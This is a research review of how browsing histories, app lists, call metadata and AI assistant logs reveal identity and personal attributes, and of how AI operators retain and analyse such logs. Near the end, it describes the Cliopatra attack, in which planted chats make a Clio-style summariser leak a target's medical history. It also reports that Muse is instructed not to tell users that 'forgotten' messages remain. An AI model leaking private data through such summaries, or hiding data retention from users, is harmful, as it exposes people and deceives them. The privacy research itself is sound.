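In 2012, Olejnik, Castelluccia and Janc studied browsing histories using a flaw in web browsers that let a site check which of 6,000 links a visitor had already opened. Of 382,269 histories, 94% were unique. But a unique history is useful for tracking only if it stays similar over time, and Olejnik (2020) reported that 38% of histories were stable.

Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the study at Mozilla and tested recognition directly. About 52,000 users of Mozilla's Firefox browser let them record two weeks of browsing, separated by a week's pause. For each user, the researchers looked for the second-week history most similar to the first-week one, measuring similarity as the number of sites in both histories divided by the number in either. If someone visits 20 sites each week and 12 are the same, the similarity is 12/28,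 or 0.43.

| What the observer sees | Users with a unique history | Users recognised in the second week |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 most visited sites | 67% | Under 10% |
| 281 topics instead of sites | 81% | 8% |
| All sites (the top 10,000 for recognition) | 98% | About 50% |

Bird and colleagues report higher uniqueness figures, such as 95% for the 100 most visited sites, but these are shares of distinct histories, so a history shared by 500 people counts only once. The table's second column instead shows unique histories as a share of all 51,977 users.

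The recognition rates come from the 19,263 people who had visited more than 50 sites over the two weeks. The median user had visited only 34, so the test excluded the typical user. Among people with more than 150 sites, the rate reached about 80%, but that pool had only 1,766 people, and a smaller pool makes recognition easier. In the researchers' simulations, cutting the pool to a tenth of its size raised the rate by roughly ten percentage points.

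In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2023) obtained higher re-identification rates from less data. They studied 2,148 Germans and found that 95% had a unique set of four most visited sites. With ten hours of browsing, they could match 80% of people to their next ten hours by their ten most visited sites, and 90% by their top 15. With only two hours of browsing, they could still match 65% by their top 15. However, the two periods were consecutive, and the pool was about a ninth the size of Mozilla's. The version published in 2025 describes the result as "short-term re-identifiability".

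### Two years and 150,000 users

People who want to avoid tracking often delete their cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a browser. The tracker then has an old history and a new one, and does not know that both came from the same browser. *Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025) tested whether browsing habits could link the two.

The researchers used data from a Japanese security company's browser toolbar, which had about 150,000 users a day and recorded 25 months of browsing. For each day, they counted a person's visits to each of the 10,000 most popular sites and gave less weight to the most widely used sites. They trained a neural network on days before a cut-off date, then tested whether it could identify a user from a single later day of browsing.

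With 150,000 candidates, the F1 was about 0.4. The network was better at narrowing down the candidates, ranking the right person among the ten most likely in over 55% of cases. On average, though, about 8,000 people remained as plausible as the right one, because a minority of days contained almost no identifying information. Most users had at least one such day.

The network identified people more accurately when it had more days of their history, up to a point. Most of the benefit from history before the cut-off came from the first 15 to 25 days, while the gains from history after the cut-off levelled off at around ten days. When Crichton and colleagues combined 50 days from after the cut-off for each person, the network picked the right person out of 25,000 in 71.5% of cases.

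The habits changed slowly. Again with 25,000 people, F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.34 as the gap between the two histories grew from zero to 540 days, but it was still far above chance. This test included only people who had browsed on at least 15 days in every three-month period, and people with less regular habits might be harder to recognise.

### Short, shared and partly blocked histories

Researchers disagree about how much an observer can do with a short history. Crichton and colleagues stress that users lost 78–85% of their anonymity within five page requests, or about a minute of browsing. But among 25,000 people, losing 80% of one's anonymity still leaves 5,000 candidates. This could be enough to choose an advertisement, as Crichton and colleagues suggest, but not to name anyone. Bird and colleagues looked for exact matches and found that people who visited few sites were much harder to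 recognise. They considered their recognition rates conservative, since a tracking company could also use visit times, visit counts and network addresses.

Sharing a computer can make a user's attributes harder to infer without making the browser harder to recognise. Bird and colleagues could identify only browsers, some of which several people may have used, but a family's combined history can be just as distinctive as one person's. Guessing an attribute such as gender would be harder if the history included visits to both Lancôme and ESPN. Goel and colleagues largely avoided this problem because Nielsen required people on shared computers to log in separately. Their accuracy may therefore not hold for an ordinary household's history.

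Blocking some trackers reduces what each company sees. Oliveira and colleagues found that 82% of their users had a unique set of five sites even when only the 100 most popular sites were counted, and concluded that an observer could identify most people from very few sites. Mozilla's results are a reason to doubt this, because its researchers recognised fewer than 10% of people a week later from that many sites. But the largest companies see far more. Google's parent company had content on 9,823 of the 10,000 most visited sites in Mozilla's data, and Facebook on 7,348. Bird and colleagues calculated that either company could recognise almost as many people as an observer with the full histories, but did not claim that either does so.

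A tracker also needs another way to follow a person while it collects the first history, such as a cookie or an email address. If it has one, it may have little use for browsing habits. Narayanan and Shmatikov noted in 2019 that companies mostly join records using scrambled phone numbers or email addresses, without sophisticated matching. Habits are more useful when those identifiers are missing, such as after someone deletes their cookies or when an organisation releases "anonymous" logs. Schneier argued in *Anonymity and the Netflix Dataset* (2007) that nobody should rely on such anonymity until experts have tried to break it.

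### Choice, topic and time

A site visit is evidence about a person only if that person chose to make it. Some browsers in the Mozilla study had loaded one or two sites hundreds of thousands of times, probably because of add-ons that automated a task. Bird and colleagues recorded only whether a user had visited a site, so these repeated loads did not distort their results, as they would have with a method that counted visits.

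Specialised sites are more informative than general ones, both for guessing people's attributes and for recognising them. Social media, email, games, portals and search made up more than half of all page views in the Nielsen panel, with social media alone making up a quarter. Almost everyone uses these kinds of site, so a visit to one reveals little about a person's interests. Crichton and colleagues found that a day's browsing was easier to link to the person if it included a site they visited much more than other people did, and harder if it covered a wide variety of sites.

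Long observation makes up for weak evidence, as long as all the visits stay linked to the same person. In an experiment cited by Crichton and colleagues, Herrmann and others studied the website addresses that 3,600 people's devices looked up. They linked 34% of cases to the right person using one minute of activity and 98% using 28 days.

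## Installed apps, app use and phone records

The list of apps on a phone is the older kind of record most similar to a list of the tools an agent has called. It names a few dozen programs, each with its own purpose, but doesn't show what the person did in them. A log of app use also shows which apps the person opened and when. Call records show which numbers the person called or texted, when, and how long each call lasted. Researchers have tried to infer attributes from all three without reading anyone's messages.

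App lists were once easy to obtain. Seneviratne, Seneviratne and colleagues (2015) warned in *Your Installed Apps Reveal Your Gender and More!* that any app developer could collect the list of a phone's other apps without the user's knowledge. Tracking companies whose code developers built into their apps could do the same. Slides by two of the same researchers, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, cover 22 leading trackers, of which two, InMobi and Tapjoy, collected the list. InMobi had code on 79% of the phones in the sample, and Tapjoy had code on 55%.

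### One app as evidence

Seneviratne and Seneviratne also describe an experiment in which 369 volunteers and paid online workers installed an Android app that uploaded a list of their other apps. Of these people, 231 answered questions about themselves.

The researchers trained a program to read an app's description and decide whether the app was relevant to an attribute, such as a particular religion or having young children. They then predicted that a user had the attribute if the phone contained at least one relevant app, or at least two or three under stricter rules. Each cell of the table gives precision, then recall:

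| Attribute | One app or more | Two or more | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion (four religions combined) | 90%, 24% | 100%, 5% | 100%, 3% |
| Mother tongue other than English | 62%, 33% | 86%, 25% | 82%, 19% |
| Single | 70%, 26% | 100%, 10% | 100%, 2% |
| Parent of a child under ten | 53%, 26% | 78%, 10% | 100%, 7% |

A single app was good evidence of religion. The one-app rule identified about 19 of the 79 Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists in the sample and made about two mistakes. The two-app rule missed most of those 19, because many people had only one app related to their religion. The perfect precision in that column is therefore based on about four people.

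Inferring language was different because some phones came with foreign-language apps that the owner had not chosen, which caused many false matches. People who spoke another language often had several apps in it, so requiring a second app raised precision considerably and lowered recall only slightly. The results were worst for parents, because adults also play games made for children.

Recall was low for every attribute. Even the one-app rule missed three-quarters of the religious users, so not having a religious app is poor evidence that someone has no religion. The method also worked less well for people who had only pre-installed apps and a few popular ones.

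### Weak evidence from many apps

Seneviratne and colleagues could not use the same method for gender, which they could not tie directly to individual apps, so they trained classifiers on the app lists of 218 people, 60% of them men. The best classifier used the apps' categories and the words in their descriptions. It was about 70% accurate, compared with 60% for always guessing "man", and had an AUC of 0.74. Another classifier, which used only the number of apps and their prices, was also 60% accurate, but its AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

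In *You Are What Apps You Use*, Malmi and Weber (2016) studied a much larger sample of 3,760 Android users from a US panel recruited to represent the population. They recorded which apps each person opened at least once in a month (83 on average), ignoring how often or when. They fitted a logistic regression with one weight per app, as in the film studies, and balanced the groups so that a blind guess would be right 50% of the time for every attribute.

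| Attribute | Groups | Accuracy | AUC | Some of the most telling apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male or female | 82.3% | 0.90 | ESPN, Grindr (men); Pinterest, Period Tracker (women) |
| Age | 18–32 or older | 77.1% | 0.85 | Snapchat (younger); BINGO Blitz (older) |
| Race | White or non-white | 72.7% | 0.80 | Not listed |
| Marital status | Married or single | 72.5% | 0.79 | Zillow, ClassDojo (married); OkCupid, Tinder (single) |
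| Children | None or at least one | 63.5% | 0.69 | Not listed |
| Household income | Up to $40,000 or more | 60.3% | 0.65 | Job Search (lower); Fitbit, LinkedIn (higher) |

These accuracies are not comparable with those from Goel and colleagues' study of browsing, which did not balance its groups. For race, accuracy was 82% with websites and 73% with apps, but the AUCs were close, at 0.83 and 0.80. Apps predicted gender better than websites did, but income less well, although the two studies divided incomes at different points.

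Using a specialised app can be almost conclusive evidence of a user's attribute. In a balanced sample, 97% of the people who had opened Period Tracker were women, or odds of about 32 to 1. For Pinterest the share was 76%, or about 3 to 1. Android's Email app was one of the better predictors of being over 32, but only 53% of its users were in that group, barely better than even odds. However, only 79 people had used Period Tracker, compared with 736 for Pinterest and 1,687 for Email, so for most people an observer has to combine many weak clues, as with websites.

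Rare apps together added a lot to accuracy. When Malmi and Weber kept only the 125 apps that at least 10% of people used, their accuracy at predicting gender fell from 82.3% to 73.6%. It fell to 74.6% when they replaced the apps with counts for 48 store categories. A category such as "health" could include both a period tracker and a running app, so the category alone is a weaker clue to gender than the period tracker.

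An app can also be evidence of more than one attribute. Malmi and Weber found that Gospel Library, an app from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, was among the best predictors of being married. They did not try to infer religion, but an observer could guess it from that app without a classifier.

Average accuracy across all the attributes was about ten percentage points higher for people with 100 apps than for people with 20, and then declined for people with more than 100. Malmi and Weber conclude that using a lot of apps increases privacy. But they compared different people, so their test doesn't show that installing more apps would make anyone harder to classify.

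Attributes less connected to everyday needs are harder to infer. For *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (2017), Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues collected a month of phone or desktop data from 7,633 Americans, including phone data from 2,625 of them. Their models predicted demographic attributes well, but did worse on moral views and personal values.

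### Personality from patterns of use

For *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) used an app to log 30 days of phone use by each of 624 volunteers in Germany, about 25 million events in total. These included calls, the length of text messages, apps opened, music, location and battery charging. The app did not record the content of messages or calls, and it scrambled phone numbers so that the researchers could count contacts without identifying them.

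The researchers turned these events into 1,821 measurements per person, such as the average number of calls at night. They used a random forest to predict each person's scores on a 300-item personality questionnaire. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which divides people by a series of cut-offs, for example more or fewer than three calls a day.

| Trait | Correlation with questionnaire score | Some of the strongest predictors |
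|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.37 | Outgoing calls per day, calls at night |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | Time of last phone use, regularity of first use on weekdays, weather apps at night |
| Openness | 0.29 | Length of text messages, number of photos, time in sports news apps |
| Emotional stability | Not predicted overall | Number of calls, for one narrower trait |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 (failed) | None |

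The questionnaire also measured 30 narrower traits. The highest correlation was 0.40, for sociableness. Of the traits within emotional stability, only carefreeness (0.22) and self-consciousness (0.32) were predictable. The correlations are similar to those for predictions from social media.

Communication contributed most to the predictions on average. App use and the contrast between day and night activity each contributed about half as much, and location added nothing. People who opened sports news apps less often tended to score higher on openness, and people who started and stopped using their phones earlier in the day tended to score higher on conscientiousness. One of the best predictors of love of order was how full the battery was when the person unplugged the phone.

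An earlier study, *Phone-based metric as a predictor for basic personality traits* (Mønsted, Mollgaard and Mathiesen, 2018), had weaker results. It used phone records from 636 students at a Danish university to try to predict whether each student was in the bottom, middle or top third for each trait. Only the predictions for extraversion were more accurate than always guessing the most common third. They were correct about 45% of the time instead of a third, a relative improvement of 36%.

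Mønsted and colleagues also tried to explain why previous researchers had reported high scores for all five traits. They took a public dataset of 38 people and chose the most useful measurements using everyone in it, including the people they would test the classifier on. The classifier then appeared to beat the baseline by 31% on average. When they chose the measurements from the training data alone, the gains were too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. With so many measurements and so few people, some measurements will match the personality scores by chance.

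Stachl and colleagues kept their test data separate, so this mistake can't explain their results for openness and conscientiousness. The difference is more likely due to the Danish data, which covered calls, texts, movements and social contacts but not app use. Both samples were mostly young, educated people, whose routines may vary less than those of the general population or differ in other ways.

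### Whom people call

An observer of call records first has to find out who each phone number belongs to. Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler (2014), in *MetaPhone the sensitivity of telephone metadata*, did this with public business directories. Their 546 volunteers had contacted 33,688 different numbers, and the directories matched 18% of those numbers. The researchers then labelled the organisations that seemed related to something sensitive, usually from the name alone.

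Over a few months, 57% of the volunteers had been in contact with a health service, 8% with a religious organisation and 7% with a gun shop or gun repairer. Medical specialities were easy to recognise, and 8% had contacted mental health or family services. Contact with a health service reveals little about a person, since more than half the volunteers had it. Contact with an oncologist, which 1% had, reveals much more, but the patient could be a relative.

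Mayer and Mutchler guessed that people belonged to the religion whose organisations they phoned most. The guess was right for 11 of the 15 people whose religion they could check on Facebook. Fifteen people are too few to measure the method's accuracy, and since most Americans are Christian, guessing that all 15 were Christian might have done nearly as well.

Several calls together often suggested something more specific. The report describes five cases:

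| Calls | What they suggest | Checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologists, a specialist pharmacy, a rare-disease service and a hotline for a drug used only for relapsing multiple sclerosis | Multiple sclerosis | No |
| Cardiologists, a laboratory, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart monitor | An irregular heartbeat | Yes, from public sources |
| A shop specialising in AR rifles and a manufacturer of them | Ownership of such a rifle | Yes, from public sources |
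| A home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a shop for cannabis users, all within three weeks | Growing cannabis | No |
| A long early call to a sister, calls to Planned Parenthood two days later, and more after two weeks and a further month | A pregnancy, perhaps an abortion | No |

The researchers did not contact the other three people because the matters were so sensitive. They chose these cases because they were striking, so we cannot estimate from two confirmations how often such guesses are right. The last case has other possible explanations, such as contraception or a health check, which Planned Parenthood also provides.

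The five cases depend on different parts of the record. Calls to the multiple sclerosis hotline would be strong evidence on their own, whatever their time or order. Calls to a hardware store and a locksmith mean nothing individually, and the guess about cannabis depends on how close in time they were to calls to the more specialised shops. Only the last case depends much on the sequence of calls and the gaps between them.

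Mayer, Mutchler and John Mitchell later published a larger study, *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Stanford News, 2016). According to PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think*, the study covered 823 adults, about 252,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. The researchers assumed that people mostly call businesses near their homes, so they estimated each person's home as the middle of the largest cluster of businesses that person had called. Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* reports that this estimate matched the current city on the person's Facebook profile in 57% of cases. It also reports accuracies above 50% for relationship status and for identifying romantic partners. That accuracy might be no better than chance for a question with two answers, but it is a much stronger result for picking the right partner from someone's contacts.

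### How few apps single someone out

App lists can also help an observer re-identify people. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* (Sekara, Alessandretti et al., 2021) studied a year of app use by 3.5 million owners of Sony phones in 33 countries. Over the year, 99.7% of them used a unique set of apps, not counting those that came with the phone.

The four least popular apps that a person used were enough to single out 91.2% of people, while four of their apps chosen at random singled out only 21.8%. Singling out one person among 3.5 million takes nearly 22 bits of information, in the measure that Narayanan and Shmatikov used. It would take about 22 independent apps to provide that much if half of all people used each one, but only four if one person in 43 used each. Most of the 1.1 million apps in the data had very few users, so many people had at least one app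 that greatly narrowed the candidates.

Sekara and colleagues call both choosing apps at random and choosing the rarest apps unrealistic. They treat the first as a baseline and the second as an upper bound. An observer who learns about someone's apps from conversation or a public post would probably know some popular ones and some unusual ones.

An earlier paper, *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications* (Achara, Acs and Castelluccia, 2015), found that any four installed apps singled out a user more than 95% of the time. Sekara and colleagues say that their 91.2% confirms this, but that figure is for the rarest apps, so their 21.8% for any four apps seems the fairer comparison. Much of the gap probably comes from the number of people, since Achara and colleagues had only 54,893. Sekara and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared samples of 20,000 people, each from a single country.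 Five random apps singled out between 41% of people in Finland and 67% in the United States.

As with browsing histories, a unique set of apps may not stay recognisable over time. The average person used 23 apps in a month but 76 over the year, so lists from different months could differ considerably. Sekara and colleagues did not test whether they could match one month's list to another's. They found that people's sets were more distinctive from June to August, when many people used travel, sports and fitness apps.

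### What the inferences depended on

All the results from app lists depend on which apps are listed. Malmi and Weber's classifier would make the same prediction whether someone opened Tinder once or every night, and regardless of which apps they opened before or after it. The inference can therefore work with very little data, but the observer must know what each app is. Encrypting the names would defeat the method that uses app descriptions, but not a classifier trained on labelled users, provided that each app had the same code on everyone's phone.

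Such a classifier needs many labelled users. The accuracy of Malmi and Weber's gender predictions rose by more than ten percentage points when they increased the training data from 100 people to 2,300. With 174 people, accuracy was about 68%, close to Seneviratne and colleagues' result. Small samples do much worse because they contain too few users of each rare app.

The inferences about health from call records also depend on the identity of the person or organisation called. Mayer and Mutchler needed no training data because a name, such as a cardiology clinic's, already suggested the attribute. But they could not identify 82% of the numbers from their directories, so their inferences left out anything those calls might have revealed.

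The personality results depend much more on how much and when people used their phones. An observer could predict extraversion from the number of calls without knowing whom the person called, and conscientiousness partly from the hours when the person used the phone. Averages like these require fairly long records, and Stachl and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than 15 days of data.

Stachl and colleagues measured when people used their phones and how regular their habits were, but did not test whether the order in which people opened apps revealed anything. The Planned Parenthood case is the only example here in which much of the evidence came from the order of events, and nobody checked it. Researchers have since tested the effect of order directly, on the tool calls of AI agents.

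## What AI assistants record, and designs that record less

An assistant's operator can hold several of the older kinds of record at once. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists prompts, files and generated answers, along with a phone's installed apps, its call and message logs, and the addresses of pages the user shares from Chrome. Which phone data Google collects depends on the permissions the user grants. Operators differ in how long they keep data, who may read it and what a user can delete.

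### Gemini

Google collects data from connected apps and MCP tools, and information about the steps its software takes to complete a task, including the model's "thinking steps". Gemini's agent, Spark, can also use a remote browser, and Google processes page content and login cookies from it. Google's notice has no separate category for a user's approvals of actions, and no separate retention period for arguments or results.

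Google's Keep Activity setting mostly determines how long it keeps a chat. While the setting is on, Google saves chats for 18 months unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no limit. It trains models on them, and human reviewers read some of them. With the setting off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. But the agent Spark works only with Keep Activity on, so its users have to accept the longer period and the training.

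Deleting this activity leaves some data behind. Google keeps chats that reviewers have read, disconnected from the account, for up to three years. Users have to delete Spark's browser data separately, and other services keep whatever Gemini sent them. Google also keeps information about how often someone uses Gemini until they delete their whole Google account.

Before storing a device's location with the activity, Google blurs it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. The blurring doesn't apply to places named in the conversation, so if the Vienna traveller types the hotel's address, it stays in the saved chat.

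### ChatGPT and dots

In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as always-on agents. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). In December, the company opened dots to Plus subscribers and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

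*ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (Xcelcor, 2026), a guide based on OpenAI's help pages, reports that a dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers and that users can see each step of a task in an Activity view. A user approves a login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so a list of approvals would omit most later visits. The guide gives no retention period for Activity view entries.

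By default, OpenAI may train models on content from personal accounts, but users can opt out. The same setting covers a dot's actions and data from connected apps, although OpenAI excludes some tool responses. According to the help page for its Mac app, OpenAI removes deleted chats and files within 30 days, except copies that it has separated from the account or must keep for legal or security reasons. OpenAI uses cookies to remember the preferences of people who are not logged in, and these cookies could also let it link their visits.

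### Claude and Claude Code

Anthropic announced new consumer terms in August 2025 under which users choose whether it may train on their chats and sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. It keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and 30 days if they refuse. When Anthropic asked existing users to choose, the training setting was on by default.

Claude Code runs on the user's machine but has to send prompts, and whatever it reads from files, to a model in the cloud. It also sends telemetry, or automatic reports on how the software is running. In 2025, Anthropic's *Data policies* described this telemetry as covering speed, reliability and usage patterns, but not code or file paths. For sessions in Anthropic's cloud, all outgoing traffic passed through a proxy that kept an audit log. Claude Code sometimes asks for feedback and offers to upload the session's transcript. Anthropic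 receives the transcript only if the user selects "Yes", and does not train on it.

### Muse

Meta's Muse, also launched in September 2026, can order groceries or phone customer service for its user, as ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) describes. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. The user can read its files and session logs, which were the basis of TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026).

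The instructions in those files tell Muse to update written profiles of the user and the user's contacts every hour. The profiles cover how people met, their disputes, and goals the user has "not said out loud". The log therefore already contains inferences, including some about people who have never used Muse, and anyone who obtained the log could read them without a classifier.

Meta told TIME that its advertising system does not receive the data. Muse does send Meta "lessons" from its interactions, after removing names and other identifying details. Users can tell Muse to forget something, but the original message may stay in the chat, and Muse has instructions not to mention this. TIME gives no retention period for the session logs and does not report whether staff can read them. Walsh, a critic of the product, writes in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* (2026)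 that Meta trains on Muse activity by default and used undisclosed human contractors. This is weaker evidence than files that any user can open. *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) counts 31 types of data in Muse's privacy disclosures, but the count doesn't show how much data Meta holds or for how long.

| | ChatGPT and dots | Claude and Claude Code | Gemini and Spark | Muse |
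|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of agent's work | Each step, in the Activity view | Session transcripts; tool activity that employers can export | Steps, connected-app data, browser pages | Session logs and profiles |
| Retention | Chats until deleted; no period published in Xcelcor's guide for dots' activity | 30 days, or up to five years with training | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Undisclosed in TIME's report |
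| Training on personal accounts | On by default | User chooses | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | De-identified "lessons"; the rest disputed |
| What may survive deletion | Copies separated from the account or kept for legal or security reasons | Sessions flagged for misuse | Chats that reviewers have read; usage frequency | The original message, after "forget" |

### Copies outside the platform

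Deleting a chat doesn't delete the copies that other parties hold. Every tool server can keep the calls it receives under its own policy. Google warns that it does not control, monitor or secure MCP servers that users add themselves.

Employers may also have a copy. Anthropic lets organisations export their staff's Claude Code usage, costs and tool activity to their own monitoring systems. When a company uses ChatGPT's agents in Slack, the workspace's administrators set the retention period. Who holds the data also depends on where the model runs. Anthropic holds the retained data when a customer uses Anthropic's own platform on Amazon's cloud, but data from Bedrock, Amazon's competing service, stays with Amazon.

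Many people use a model through another company's app. OpenAI recommends that such apps send a "safety identifier" with each request, made by hashing the person's user name or email address. Hashing turns the name or address into a random-looking string that is the same every time, so OpenAI can link all of that person's requests within the app without seeing the name or address. Unless the developer mixes in a secret value, anyone who has the identifiers could hash a list of email addresses and look for matches.

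Add-on software creates further logs. Not Diamond, which chooses a model for each Claude Code request, always collects request metadata, token counts (the amount of text processed) and the models it chose. It keeps these for 18 months, according to Not Diamond's *Data Retention*, and collects more sensitive fields only if an administrator opts in. The coding agent Cline reports which tools and commands people use but not their code. The studies of phone apps showed that a list of app names can be enough to infer someone's gender or religion, so these fields may not be as harmless as the companies assume. The risk is probably smaller for coding tools because most programmers use the same few tools.

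### What monitoring software records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for reporting what software is doing, and developers use it to find faults and track costs. Its conventions for generative AI name the fields that a monitoring program should use, and they label the ones with content as "opt-in". The late-2025 version treated the main fields as follows:

| Field | Recorded by default? |
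|---|---|
| Type of operation, such as a chat request or a tool call | Yes |
| Model and provider | Yes |
| Start time, duration and type of error | Yes |
| Number of tokens read and written | Yes |
| Name of the tool | Yes |
| Conversation identifier | Yes, if the software has one |
| Instructions to the model, and messages in both directions | No, opt-in |
| Arguments of a tool call | No, opt-in |
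| Result of a tool call | No, opt-in |

With these defaults, the Vienna task would leave only metadata, and perhaps an identifier that links the six calls. The metadata would not reveal the halal search, because the tools have general names. But a tool name like "find_prayer_times" would reveal much of a call's content.

The conventions are only guidance. Traceloop's OpenLLMetry, a widely used set of add-ons for OpenTelemetry, records prompts and answers unless a developer turns that off. Claude Code's exports follow the conventions more closely. They record the length of a prompt by default and its text only if an administrator enables this. They also record whether the user accepted or rejected each tool call, so an employer can have a log of these decisions that does not appear in the conversation.

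### Logs as evidence in court

A court can order a company to keep logs beyond its usual retention period. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on the newspaper's articles, and the newspaper's lawyers wanted to search ChatGPT's logs for copied text. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and much of the traffic from apps built on OpenAI's models, but not Enterprise customers or those with zero-retention agreements.

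OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, except for certain accounts the plaintiffs had flagged. The company still had to keep the data it had already preserved. So for several months, many users who deleted a conversation did not get the deletion that OpenAI's policy had promised.

In November 2025, Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million complete conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample for relevant ones instead. Wang rejected this, noting that the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the data. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, partly because users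 had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

Random sampling makes it difficult to link one person's conversations. If the sample contains about one conversation in 1,000, someone with 100 conversations will most likely have none in it and will very rarely have two. But each log is a whole conversation, which can be long, and removing names and addresses does not remove the job, small town and symptoms that someone described in it. The AOL release showed that such details can be enough to identify a person.

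### Clio's summaries

Companies also analyse logs themselves, to learn what people use their assistants for and to find misuse. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio* how Anthropic does this without having analysts read the conversations:

1. A language model reads each conversation and summarises aspects of it, such as the task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out identifying details.
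2. Another program turns each summary into a vector and groups similar ones by *k*-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. A model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
4. Clio drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
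5. A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify someone.
6. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse.

The Vienna conversation might be summarized as "planning a day in a city with dietary and access requirements", then grouped with thousands of others under "plan travel itineraries". The analyst would see the group's description and size.

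To test whether the groups were right, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They then ran Clio on a million real conversations and found, for example, that more than 10% were about developing web and mobile apps.

In the privacy test, a language model rated how easily the text at each stage could identify someone. The proportion of private material fell from stage to stage. However, the summariser was also a language model, so the two may have overlooked the same things. The test also covered only ordinary use, not deliberate attempts to extract information.

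### An attack on Clio, and a stronger guarantee

Minimum group sizes rely on the accounts in a group belonging to different people. If the minimum is 50 accounts, an attacker with 49 can write conversations that closely resemble a target's. Clio may then group these with the target's conversations, and the group passes the size check although the target is the only real user in it.

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that plants specially written chats in a Clio-style system so that its published descriptions reveal a target's medical history. An attacker who knew only the target's basic demographics and one symptom succeeded in 39% of cases. The rate came close to 100% with some other models and with more knowledge about the target. A model assigned to check the descriptions did not reliably catch the leaks. The target chats were artificial, and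 a real attacker would also need to see the output, which Anthropic publishes only in part. The result is still a good reason not to treat instructions to a model as a guarantee of privacy.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can change the published result. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of conversations that differ in only one, and *M* the analysis, which includes some randomness. For every set of possible outputs *S*, the method has to satisfy

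Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, adding the target's conversation can make any output at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. This holds however many chats an attacker plants.

Urania obtains this guarantee by adding noise when it groups conversations and counts keywords, then having a model write each description from the keywords alone. The noise hides rare topics, which may be the ones that someone looking for misuse wants to find. The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so a person with hundreds on the same subject has less protection.

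Neither design reduces what the company stores. Clio restricts what analysts see, but the original conversations stay on Anthropic's servers for the usual retention period, during which a court could still order Anthropic to hand them over or a thief could steal them.

### Studying tool calls separately

Anthropic applied the same approach to agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who had built their own agents on its models. A model rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be acting. Clio then grouped similar calls.

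About half of the calls were for software engineering. By the model's estimate, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These estimates were based on the context sent with each call, so they don't account for safeguards that the customer had built elsewhere.

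Anthropic could not reliably join these customers' requests into sessions, so it analysed each call separately. This is better for privacy because an analyst can't combine clues from different calls. The calls from Claude Code came in complete sessions, and Anthropic used them to study how people's habits changed with experience, which required linking each person's sessions. It found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%.

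### Zero retention

Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider processes a request and then discards it. This protects against later thefts and court orders. The 2025 preservation order did not cover OpenAI's customers with such agreements because there were no stored logs.

These agreements are mostly for businesses. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, they do not cover the ordinary Team and Enterprise versions of Claude, although some Enterprise customers can get one for Claude Code. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, unless it specifically authorises an exception. Even with an agreement, Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if it is flagged for breaking the rules.

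Retaining data helps a provider detect misuse spread over many requests, so safety monitoring conflicts with the privacy gained by not retaining it. OpenAI is trying to reconcile the two through Private Safety Processing, which *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes as a way to monitor for risky activity while supporting zero retention. The feature was still in preview in August 2026.

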